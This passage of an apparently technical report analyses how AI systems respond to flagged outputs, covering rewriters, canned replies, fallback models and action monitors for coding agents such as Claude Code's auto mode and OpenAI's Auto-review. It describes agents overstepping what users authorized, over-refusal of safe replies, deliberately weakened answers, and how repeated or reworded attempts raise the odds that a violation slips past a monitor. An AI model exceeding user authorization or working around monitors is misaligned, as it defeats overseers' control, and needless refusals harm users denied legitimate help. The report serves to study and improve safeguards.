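Many of the Microsoft rewrites passed the filter by becoming vaguer. One user asked about dating apps for people interested in fetishes and BDSM. The original reply named several platforms, and annotators rated its sexual content High. The rewrite named no platforms and described the users as people interested in "alternative lifestyles, personal growth, or community-based experiences". It kept sensible advice about privacy, checking identities and meeting in public places. The annotators judged it safe and relevant, although it wouldn't have helped anyone compare apps.

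The rewriter here used milder terms for the same subject, much as a paraphrased violation would, but also removed the specific content. Annotators can see the removal by comparing the two texts, but the filter would have given the same verdict if the rewriter had only made the vocabulary milder.

Refusals lost more. The router sent 83 of the 120 flagged replies to the refusal branch, and at most 16 of them contained a violation, so at least 67 were safe and relevant. One of these replies answered a claim that Hindus are less intelligent by explaining why the claim has no scientific basis and what does account for differences between groups. The replacement said that the request violated a policy on stereotypes and suggested exploring "evidence-based discussions" instead. Both versions received the top relevance score, so the replacement did not lower the usefulness figure of 95.04%.

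Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 of the outputs by hand. Substantive rewrites averaged 248 words, down from 382 in the originals, and refusals averaged 61 words, down from 326. The reviewers found that some replies on subjects close to self-harm had dropped the hotline or other crisis information in the original. Their records don't show how many originals included such information, so we can't tell how often it was lost.

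This omission is dangerous because neither main measure detects it. A reply without a hotline number isn't a violation and can still be relevant. Optimizing a rewriter to pass a self-harm filter may even make it more likely to drop the number, if the filter flags words like "suicide" that usually appear beside it.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CR4T*, designed a system that rewrites a model's replies to teenagers. It has separate rules for what to remove and what to add in each of five domains. In the self-harm domain, for example, the reply should be empathetic and supportive. The system also rewrites plain refusals, because "I cannot answer that" may end a conversation in which a teenager was looking for help.

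The rules depend on assigning each prompt to the right domain. An and colleagues report 85% accuracy for their classifier, so about one prompt in seven would get rules meant for another domain. Crisis information seems too important to depend on this classifier. Ordinary code would be a simpler safeguard. Regardless of the rewriter's output, it would copy any hotline details from the flagged draft into the replacement, or add them whenever the user's message suggests a risk of self-harm.

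### JudiAct, a guard that chooses among four actions

Rewriting every flagged reply treats one that lacks a warning the same as one that gives dangerous instructions. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard called JudiAct to distinguish such cases in conversations that may include images. The paper opens with a user who asks where the elevator is and whose photo shows flames in the building. Refusing would leave the user stranded and answering directly could be fatal, so the right reply is a warning with directions to a safe way out.

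When JudiAct checks a finished answer, it chooses one of four actions. "Allow" shows the answer unchanged. "Warn" means the answer is basically permissible but needs a correction or a precaution, and it triggers one revision. "Review" means permission depends on something unknown, and the user sees a fixed request for clarification. "Refuse" replaces prohibited content with a fixed refusal.

After a "warn" decision, the model that wrote the answer also revises it, so this report calls the step revising rather than rewriting. The model sees its draft and a general instruction to correct unsafe advice, add precautions and keep what is useful. The instruction doesn't include the short notes JudiAct has already written on the relevant facts, conditions and rules. He et al. also describe no second check of the revised answer. Without one, any violation left in the revision would get through, whether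 overt or reworded.

He and colleagues tested the system on nine public benchmarks, using a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to generate the answers. Five benchmarks mainly measure whether the system avoids harmful answers. The other four also reward helpfulness and sensitivity to context. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

| Guard | Mean of all nine | Five on avoiding harm | Four on help and context |
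|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 72.33 | 76.47 | 67.15 |
| JudiAct, before the answer | 78.89 | 86.19 | 69.77 |
| JudiAct, after the answer | 78.35 | 85.97 | 68.82 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, after the answer | 77.40 | 90.11 | 61.53 |

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, a guard from earlier work, only labels answers safe or unsafe, and the test system replaced every answer labeled unsafe with a fixed refusal. This avoided more harm than JudiAct but lost more help, as one would expect when every flagged answer is refused. But the two guards also flag different answers, so their scores don't isolate the effect of revising. To isolate it, He and colleagues would have had to keep JudiAct's verdicts and replace each revision with a refusal.

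The published figures on how often JudiAct took each action suggest that revision explains only part of the gain. On SIUO, a benchmark that requires answers to be both safe and effective, JudiAct sent 15.4% of answers for revision and refused 15.8%. The joint score hardly changed (46.7% with the guard, 47.3% without). Since SIUO counts refusals as ineffective, revision may have offset the points lost to refusals, or the refused answers may have been ones that would have failed anyway.

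On a set of physical tasks for household robots and similar systems, few answers were revised because JudiAct warned on only about 4% of them. The share of unsafe tasks handled correctly rose from 5.5% to 83.9%, but the share for safe tasks fell from 97.6% to 36.6%, mostly because the guard refused more than half of the answers. Checking the request before the model answered gave a better balance, with 63.4% of unsafe tasks and 68.9% of safe ones handled correctly.

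A language model did most of the scoring. Two people checked 150 of its judgments without knowing which system had produced each answer, and they agreed with it in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the benchmark. That level of agreement is high enough to trust an average gain of six points across nine benchmarks, but not the small difference on SIUO.

### Regenerating and rewriting the same flagged outputs

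Neither study tested regenerating, so neither shows that a rewriter does better than asking the original model again. For the 120 flags in the Microsoft benchmark, the optimistic estimate in the section on regenerating was about 117 compliant replies and three violations, while rewriting gave 117 compliant replies and three blocks. The estimate ignored that false alarms cluster on certain prompts. A filter that flags one harmless reply about fetish dating will probably flag the next. A rewriter can avoid another flag by changing the vocabulary, which is an advantage when the flag is false. However, a fresh draft that passed would probably keep more of the detail that the rewrites lost.

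*RAIL Guard* comes closest to a direct comparison. Its evaluator scored 4,276 outputs from four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on eight qualities such as safety, privacy and transparency. The 426 outputs with an overall score below 7 out of 10 then went through three treatments of up to three attempts each. A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the original outputs averaged 4.70.

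| Treatment | Passed on all eight qualities | Passed on five qualities | Usefulness rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regenerate without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Revise with the evaluator's feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewrite by a separate safety-tuned model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The middle column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, three standards that most outputs from every model failed. Without them, regenerated outputs passed four times in five, so much of regeneration's apparent weakness came from standards that the original models rarely meet. The rewriter had instructions to satisfy all eight standards.

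These pass rates are weak evidence about violations. The same evaluator was used to guide the rewriting and revising and to judge whether they had succeeded, and no person checked the results. The company that sells the system ran the test. Only about 38 of the 4,276 outputs (0.9%) fell short on safety. Even if all of those were among the 426 flagged outputs, more than nine in ten of the flagged outputs had failed on something else, and 175 of the 426 were computer code.

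The loss of usefulness is better evidence, because the evaluator had no part in rating usefulness. Rewriting lowered the usefulness rating by more than a fifth, while regenerating and revising did not lower it. The rewritten outputs were also less similar in meaning to the originals than the revised outputs (0.76 against 0.87, where 1 means identical). Hu and colleagues' usefulness measure could not have detected such a loss, because a vague but relevant answer scores the same as a detailed one.

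## Substituting fixed text or another model's answer

Regenerating, revising and rewriting all produce new text, which can contain a violation that the monitor misses. A system can avoid this risk by showing fixed text that a person wrote and approved in advance.

The only harmful outputs that reach users are therefore the first drafts the monitor missed, the same as under blocking. An operator can be sure that the response to a flag adds no violations, even without knowing the miss rate or which prompts are likely to produce violations.

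Substituting fixed text assumes that the text follows the rules wherever it appears. If the shop in the kettle example answered every flagged refund promise with "Don't worry, we'll put this right", some customers would read that as another promise. The mistake would recur at every flag, though correcting the text once would fix it everywhere. The fixed text should skip the monitor, because a message that gives a suicide hotline, for example, contains the words that a self-harm filter detects.

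### Canned replies in early chatbots

Chatbot developers used this method before large language models were common products. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, ran a classifier on both the user's messages and the bot's replies, and tried two responses to a flag. One was a set line that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other offered to change the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. Either line then became part of the conversation history, so it could influence the model's later replies.

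They warned that conversations would suffer if the classifier flagged too many harmless remarks. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) gives an example from the same line of chatbots, in which a safety classifier flagged the reply "I'm not much of a wine drinker". The classifier had learned to spot remarks unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger online, and it may have reacted to the mention of alcohol.

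BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from Meta, also switched to a canned response after a flag. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an attempt to train the model to give such responses itself. The training examples paired unsafe conversations with the canned message, and also taught the model not to use the message in safe conversations. This removes the need for a classifier to trigger the message, but the message is no longer guaranteed, because the model can still write something else.

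### What a stock reply loses

The main drawback of fixed text is that the user loses the answer a fresh draft might have given. This loss is large on ordinary prompts in the worked example, where fresh drafts give about 43 compliant replies for every violation that passes the monitor. On violation-prone prompts, fresh drafts give only about one compliant reply for every two such violations, so fixed text looks like a good choice.

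Because a stock reply replaces every flagged draft, a stricter monitor also means losing more compliant drafts. At the stricter threshold from the section on regenerating, the monitor flags 225 compliant drafts per 1,000 ordinary turns, up from 45.

A generic apology gives the user no information about their request. Someone who asks about a sexual health symptom and is told that the service can't discuss inappropriate content may conclude that the question was shameful.

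Fixed text works best for narrow rules, where the right reply hardly varies from one customer to the next. For example, the shop could answer every flagged refund promise with "Only our returns team can approve refunds" and a link to the team. A good human agent would write roughly the same thing, and the reply is still acceptable after a false alarm if the customer was asking about a refund. Fixed text works less well when a flag can mean many things, because no single sentence suits them all.

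### GOV.UK Chat's single message

GOV.UK Chat is a British government assistant that answers questions from official guidance. *Output guardrails* (2024), which records the government digital team's decision on what to show users after a flag, says testers had exposed problems that the team didn't expect better prompts to solve. The team considered naming the check that an answer had failed, but decided to tell users only that it had failed one.

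GPT-4o checked each answer against all the rules in a single call, which was cheaper and faster than a call for each rule. The team had a deadline for a live pilot, and accepted that its messages would at first be less well designed than the rest of the service. It paid particular attention to false alarms, which would limit what the service could do, and considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot.

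That ranking makes less sense for a public service. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced in May that the chatbot was opening to all users of the GOV.UK app. In autumn 2025, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record, stated that answers still reached users only after passing the output check. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a technical description updated in April 2026, the checker now returns the numbers of the rules an answer has broken, so the system has the information needed to choose a different message for each rule.

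Much of the later work went into handling questions before they are answered. A model sorts each question by intent and picks a response strategy, so that a person who asks for advice, which the service can't give, still gets a useful next step. If the official guidance covers only part of a question, the service gives a partial answer. Ordinary code also rejects any question that contains an email address or a card number, and tells the user why. A fixed message is fine here because the check has found something specific that the user can delete.

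### How people react to refusals

For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that might be harmful. Each person read eight requests, half with an innocent motive and half with a malicious one. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to adapt them to offend people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance" and a full answer. Partial compliance meant giving general information, leaving out details that anyone could act on, and not mentioning the omission.

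It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The ratings depended mostly on how well the reply matched the participant's expectations, and hardly at all on the motive behind the request. Participants liked full answers best even when the motive was malicious, so ratings like these don't measure safety. The requests were also invented, and people may judge a refusal of their own question differently.

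Fixed text can deliver a flat refusal. If the operator writes one text for each rule, it can also give a reason and perhaps point to a safer topic. It can't deliver partial compliance, such as the rewrite in the Microsoft benchmark that discussed dating apps without naming any, because that requires new text about whatever the user asked. Partial compliance was the style of refusal that people disliked least, but it brings back the risk that fixed text removes, so the operator must decide whether the goodwill justifies a new draft.

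### Crisis referrals required by law

Some laws partly settle the question for users in danger. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025.

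What the user writes triggers the notice required by the California law, so a monitor that reads only the model's output isn't enough to comply. The law doesn't dictate the notice's wording, but fixed text is the obvious choice because a phone number must be exactly right, and some of the Microsoft rewrites left such details out.

A crisis-line notice can also appear beside a model reply that has passed the monitor, instead of replacing it. A false alarm then does little harm, because a novelist who asks about a character's suicide sees a number they don't need but still gets an answer. Showing the notice alone could leave a person in distress with a phone number and nobody to talk to in the meantime.

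### Anthropic's fallback system

Passing the request to another model avoids a blank refusal, but the replacement is again new text, and the risk it adds depends on the second model. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 as the company's most capable generally available model. Separate classifiers can decline a request before the model answers or stop a reply partway through. At launch, Anthropic called an answer from its next-best model "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

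A declined request comes back to the developer with a category.

| Category | What the request may involve | Charged if declined before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Malware or other attack tools | No |
| Bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| Frontier LLM | Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Reproducing the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

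Developers using Anthropic's API can opt in to automatic fallback, which sends the request to the model Anthropic recommends for the flagged category, or they can choose up to three fallback models themselves. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. Switching is on by default in the consumer apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

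The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Developers get the same information in a marker where the text changes from one model's to another's, but their customers see it only if the developers display it.

After a request made through the API is switched to the fallback model, later requests in that conversation go straight to that model for about an hour. Anthropic stores a fingerprint of the conversation so far, not the text. This avoids another attempt that the classifier would predictably decline, and it also prevents users from retrying the stronger model with each follow-up. However, users who move on to a harmless topic in the same conversation still get the weaker model.

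When a reply is stopped partway through, the system drops the partial text and the second model answers from scratch, unless the developer was streaming the reply to the user as the model wrote it. With streaming, the user may already have read the first part, so the second model receives that text and continues from it.

In the streamed case, the second model continues a draft that a classifier has just stopped, so this is hardly substitution. The direction of that draft is likely to influence what the second model writes. If the concern is how much knowledge the first model has, the text passed on may also contain some of that knowledge. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to discard partial output after a refusal. That seems the safer rule here too, although the user may already have read the partial output.

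### When a weaker model lowers the risk

The expected harm from a replacement answer is the probability that it breaks the rule multiplied by the damage it would do if it did. Switching to a less capable model can reduce the damage but doesn't necessarily reduce the probability.

Biology is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that they could not find elsewhere, while Opus 5 is less capable in biology and can't help such a user as much. Suppose a harmful answer from the stronger model does ten units of damage and one from the weaker model does one. Even if the weaker model gave harmful answers twice as often, switching to it would cut expected harm by 80%.

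The switches between Anthropic's other models follow the same logic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because it's less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. The more capable Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well on attack tasks as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. The classifiers thus reduce the risk to the older model's level on the requests they catch, but Fable 5 still answers the requests they miss with its full ability.

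None of this helps with a rule that any model can break. A promised refund costs the kettle shop the same whichever model promised it, and an insult or a leaked home address is just as harmful from a less capable model. If a smaller model overlooks the refund rule twice as often, switching to it doubles the expected harm from the replacements. For rules like these, the operator should choose the second model for its record of following the rule, or use fixed text.

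Anthropic's table lists no recommended fallback for requests for the model's internal reasoning. One likely reason is that another Claude model could also reveal its reasoning, so switching would achieve little.

A decent second model also makes false alarms less harmful, so the monitor can flag more outputs. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that caught almost all biology questions, knowing that many were harmless, because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions at launch, but that was an average over all users, and a biologist would have seen far more. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on rules that described harmless uses in more detail, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Even after the update, it did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

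### The dispute over invisible safeguards

One of Fable 5's safeguards originally worked without notifying users. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems used to train them. The first version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog, stated that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would give a deliberately less effective answer rather than hand over to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

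Researchers objected within hours of the launch on June 9. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported complaints from both the company's critics and safety experts who usually side with it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, treated the visible switches for biology and cybersecurity as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected instead to the hidden safeguard.

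Anthropic apologized the next day and changed the policy so that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In an explanation that Willison also reproduced, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could have a narrower target, so the company could ship it quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic concluded that choosing the hidden safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff".

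The technical argument for hiding the switch has some force, because a user who never learns of a flag gets no hint that rewording the request might help. But hiding it also makes false alarms more harmful. A researcher who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it instead of using another tool or reporting the mistake. And since any model sometimes gives poor answers, everyone doing this kind of work had reason to suspect that a poor answer had been weakened, including the great majority whose requests no classifier had flagged.

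With partial compliance, too, users aren't told that something has been left out. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated each reply just after reading it, but the reaction to Fable 5 suggests that people may feel differently about such replies once they learn that a company has been deliberately withholding help from them.

### When the user asks again

One objection to substitution is that it only leaves the rewording to the user instead of the model. Someone who gets a stock message can reword the request and ask again, and the model then writes another draft.

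The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that on the violation-prone prompts, all 725 users who see the stock message ask once more, in words that don't change the model's mix of drafts. Their second requests lead to about 130 more violations, raising the total from 180 to about 310, the same as regenerating once. Harmful exposure is still 18% of turns, because the number of turns has also grown, from 1,000 to 1,725. An operator should therefore also count violations per user or per conversation.

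Some users give up or go elsewhere instead of asking again. If one in four asked again, there would be about 33 further violations. Regenerating makes another attempt for everyone, including people who never wanted the violation and would have been content with a refusal.

Letting the user try again can also work better than having the model redraft its answer to the same prompt, because the user can change the question. The kettle customer who reads that only the returns team can approve refunds may ask how to contact the team, and the model will probably answer that without breaking any rule.

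The same freedom also helps people who want the violating output. Anthropic tells users that editing their message before retrying often helps, and this advice is as useful to someone whose request was rightly declined as it is after a false alarm. A message that names the broken rule also helps both groups. GOV.UK Chat's single message reveals less, but honest users have to guess what went wrong.

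However, the operator can limit or charge for users' repeated attempts, which would make no sense when its own software does the retrying. Anthropic counts declined requests against the customer's usage limits, and it charges for some of them to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If it declines a request before producing any output, it charges only in the three categories where it has measured few false alarms, so that honest users seldom pay for the classifier's mistakes. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand such requests of 400 tokens each would cost about $4. That won't stop a determined individual, but it adds up for anyone who sends millions of requests.

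Records probably matter more than the charge. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A person who rewords the same question twenty times leaves a pattern that no single request would show. An operator with much simpler logs can still count how many users ask again after a stock message, and have people read a sample of the replies those users get. If most of those replies are compliant answers to a clearer question, the stock message is working. If many are violations, the operator could send any question that follows a stock message to a model that breaks the rule less often.

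## Blocking an agent's action and letting it try another way

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by running commands and operating other software. When a monitor blocks one of its actions, the system reports the refusal to the agent, which usually chooses another action by itself, whereas a user who gets a stock message decides whether to ask again.

Agent actions differ from chat replies in ways that affect how to respond to a flag. A missed violation may be irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Whether an action is a violation often depends on what the user authorized. The task continues after a block, and the agent can often finish it in an acceptable way, so giving up wastes more than withholding one reply does. The agent also receives the refusal, so, as with revising, the 1/p limit on regenerating doesn't apply.

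Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data. It tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the monitor blocked the action. Assigning a narrower role would be a real repair. If the agent instead got full control by a method the monitor usually passed, that would be its equivalent of a paraphrased violation.

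### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user before running most commands, and users approved nearly all of these requests. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides instead. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Reading files changes nothing, and version control makes edits inside the project easy to review, so both normally go ahead immediately. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

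Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps hostile instructions in a web page or file from reaching the classifier. When both were included, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of real violations. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest violations, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

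The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, the same model judges the same material again, reasoning before it decides, and only this second verdict can block the action.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real violations) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
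| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 real violations were "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about one in nine of its correct flags on these actions. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for long tasks. At the first stage's false alarm rate of 8.5%, a session of 100 harmless actions would have eight or nine false alarms on average. With both stages, the rate is 0.4%, and the session would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent.

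The 17% figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Later tests found lower miss rates on other material. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands researchers planted in a study with paid testers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the code repositories and the rules for handling data. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen,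 so the improvement didn't come only from memorizing examples. But neither test measured the overeager actions behind the 17% figure, so the results don't show how far that rate has fallen.

A flag can block an action only if it is raised before the action happens. Claude Code can delegate part of a task to a second agent, and the classifier can block the delegation before the work starts. The classifier also reviews the second agent's work at the end. By then the actions have already happened, so a flag only adds a warning to the report that the first agent receives.

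### What Claude learns from a denial

Claude receives a denial in place of the action's result. In Anthropic's first description, the message included a reason and an instruction to treat the boundary in good faith, by looking for a safer path and not trying to work around the block. According to the current documentation, the message now usually contains only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". This is the grade of feedback, described earlier, that names the rule but leaves out the monitor's evidence.

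The exact wording of instructions about denials seems hard to settle. A release of Claude Code from before October 2026 included an instruction to Claude that a denial covers the outcome, not only the exact command. Anthropic reversed that change on October 7, 2026, without publishing a reason. The broader wording rules out other routes to a forbidden result, but after a false alarm it would also require the agent to abandon a legitimate goal, which may be why Anthropic withdrew it.

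The user can change some verdicts by giving real consent. Anthropic divides its blocking rules into hard and soft ones. A user can clear a soft block by naming the exact action, such as force-pushing a particular branch, but no statement of intent clears a hard block, such as the built-in rule against sending data outside. The user can also open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry. A retry after consent differs from the other retries in this report because the same action may no longer be a violation.

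If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The total limit catches denials spread over a long session. According to Anthropic, operators can't change either number, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

In Anthropic's original design, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. In the current version, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The limits therefore no longer cap the number of attempts in unattended runs, where a cap matters most because nobody is there to notice a string of denials. Continuing does prevent a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job.

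On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission, then lets the agent continue. The same day, it changed Claude Code so that, in some configurations, the tool asks the user or denies an action when Anthropic's server can't check it. Previously, Claude Code fell back to its built-in classifier. Both changes keep unreviewed actions from running, but the first gives the agent more chances to try something else without a person watching.

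### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. Anything beyond this, such as network access, requires approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user.

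In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex continued by a safer path after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Across the company's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials.

These recoveries may mostly have followed false alarms. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users themselves had approved. If all 720 requests in the snapshot had been compliant, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have produced six or seven denials, about as many as there were. Finding another path after a false alarm is valuable because it lets the work continue, but it doesn't show what the agent does after a correct flag. To learn that, someone would have to label which denied actions were violations and then check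 what Codex did instead.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. Across three types of attack, it caught 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect the agent. It did worse against injections in a test of complete tasks that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 720 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, although OpenAI released a new version soon afterward. The same evaluation provides little evidence about Claude Code's classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with the safeguards off, and none succeeded with auto mode on.

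Auto-review also gives its monitor more to read than Claude Code does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's actions and visible updates, and relevant tool results, but not hidden reasoning. The extra context can help the monitor identify what an action would affect, but it includes material that Anthropic removed from its own monitor's input because it might mislead the monitor. No published test compares the two choices on the same actions.

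After a denial, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Like the wording that Anthropic withdrew, this instruction covers the outcome as well as the command. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. If the review times out, Codex receives a message that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

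Auto-review interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. Trębacz and colleagues say the limit is meant to make Codex less likely to game the reviewer. A user can approve one retry of a denied action. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

### The arithmetic of a denial limit

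Suppose an agent keeps pursuing a forbidden result, and each attempt has the same chance m of passing the monitor. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

A limit of three consecutive denials allows three attempts, because the system stops only after the third denial. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Ending the run at the first denial would keep that chance at 17%.

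| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% (auto mode, real overeager actions) | 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |
| 9.7% (Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions) | 10% | 26% | 64% | 87% |
| 7% (auto mode, Apollo's synthetic attacks) | 7% | 20% | 52% | 77% |

The miss rates come from different test sets, so the table can't be used to rank the products. It does show that a limit of 20 offers little protection against a persistent agent, even with the lowest miss rate. The 17% figure is also uncertain, and if the true rate is anywhere from 9% to 30%, the chance of missing at least one of three attempts is roughly 25% to 65%.

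The true figure will be lower than 43% if the agent often gives up the forbidden result. Let r be the chance that it tries for the same result again after a denial. The chance that a violation passes within three attempts is then

m × (1 + (1 − m)r + (1 − m)²r²).

With m at 17%, this gives 43% if the agent always tries again, 27% if it tries again half the time, and 18.5% if it tries again one time in ten. An overeager agent that misjudged what the user wanted may well stop once it learns of the boundary. The wording of the denial and the agent's training to respect it could therefore matter more than the exact limit.

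The figure is also lower if the monitor's verdicts are correlated. A monitor that has blocked one attempt will probably block a similar one, since the danger and the user's instructions haven't changed. Suppose that for half of all forbidden results the monitor misses 34% of attempts, and for the other half it misses none. It still misses 17% on average, but the chance that it misses at least one of three attempts is 36%. If it always gave the same verdict on attempts at a given result, three attempts would be no riskier than one.

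The classifier's errors on successive actions are probably somewhat correlated. If false alarms were independent, a 0.4% rate would produce three in a row about once in 16 million sequences of three actions. Yet Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so it keeps flagging legitimate actions for the same reason. It could also miss violations repeatedly, for example by misreading the same message as consent each time.

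The figure could also be higher than 43%, because the calculation assumes that the miss rate stays at 17% after a denial. As with revised replies, the agent's next attempt may fix the problem or only change how it looks. If the chance of a miss rose to 30% on the second and third attempts, the total would be 59%. No published error rate is specific to second attempts.

All this has to be weighed against the legitimate work that false alarms interrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that auto mode checks 100,000 actions at its original error rates and that one in 1,000 is a violation. The classifier would block 83 violations, miss 17, and block about 400 compliant actions. Ending the run at every flag would therefore interrupt about 400 legitimate runs. Allowing three attempts would let through up to 26 more violations if the agent always retried a blocked violation, or one or two if it retried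 one time in ten.

So ending the run early would interrupt about 15 legitimate runs for each violation it prevented in the first case, and about 260 in the second. That is usually too many when the mistake takes ten minutes to undo, but it may not be when the agent could delete a production database. An operator could allow several attempts after a minor flag but pause at the first flag for anything irreversible, which seems better than one limit for every kind of action.

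### A guard that asks for a new plan

Most monitors only pass or flag. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested a system called TRIAD, in which a guard makes one of three decisions before each action. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Refuse" makes the agent explain that it can't comply, and ends the task. With "update", the guard sends the agent an analysis of the user's intent, the agent's reasoning and the risk, asks for a new plan, and checks that plan too. If the guard hasn't chosen "proceed" or "refuse" after three rounds of checking, the run ends without the action.

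The update decision is meant for tasks that are partly unsafe. A user may ask for something harmless, while a web page the agent reads contains instructions to do something else. Refusing the whole task would stop the attack but also deny the user's harmless request.

Sun and colleagues trained the guard, a small open model, on examples built from 5,288 agent tasks. The correct answer was "update" if injected instructions had taken over a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the user's own goal was harmful. GPT-5.4 wrote the analysis for each example, and the researchers discarded any analysis whose decision disagreed with the correct answer.

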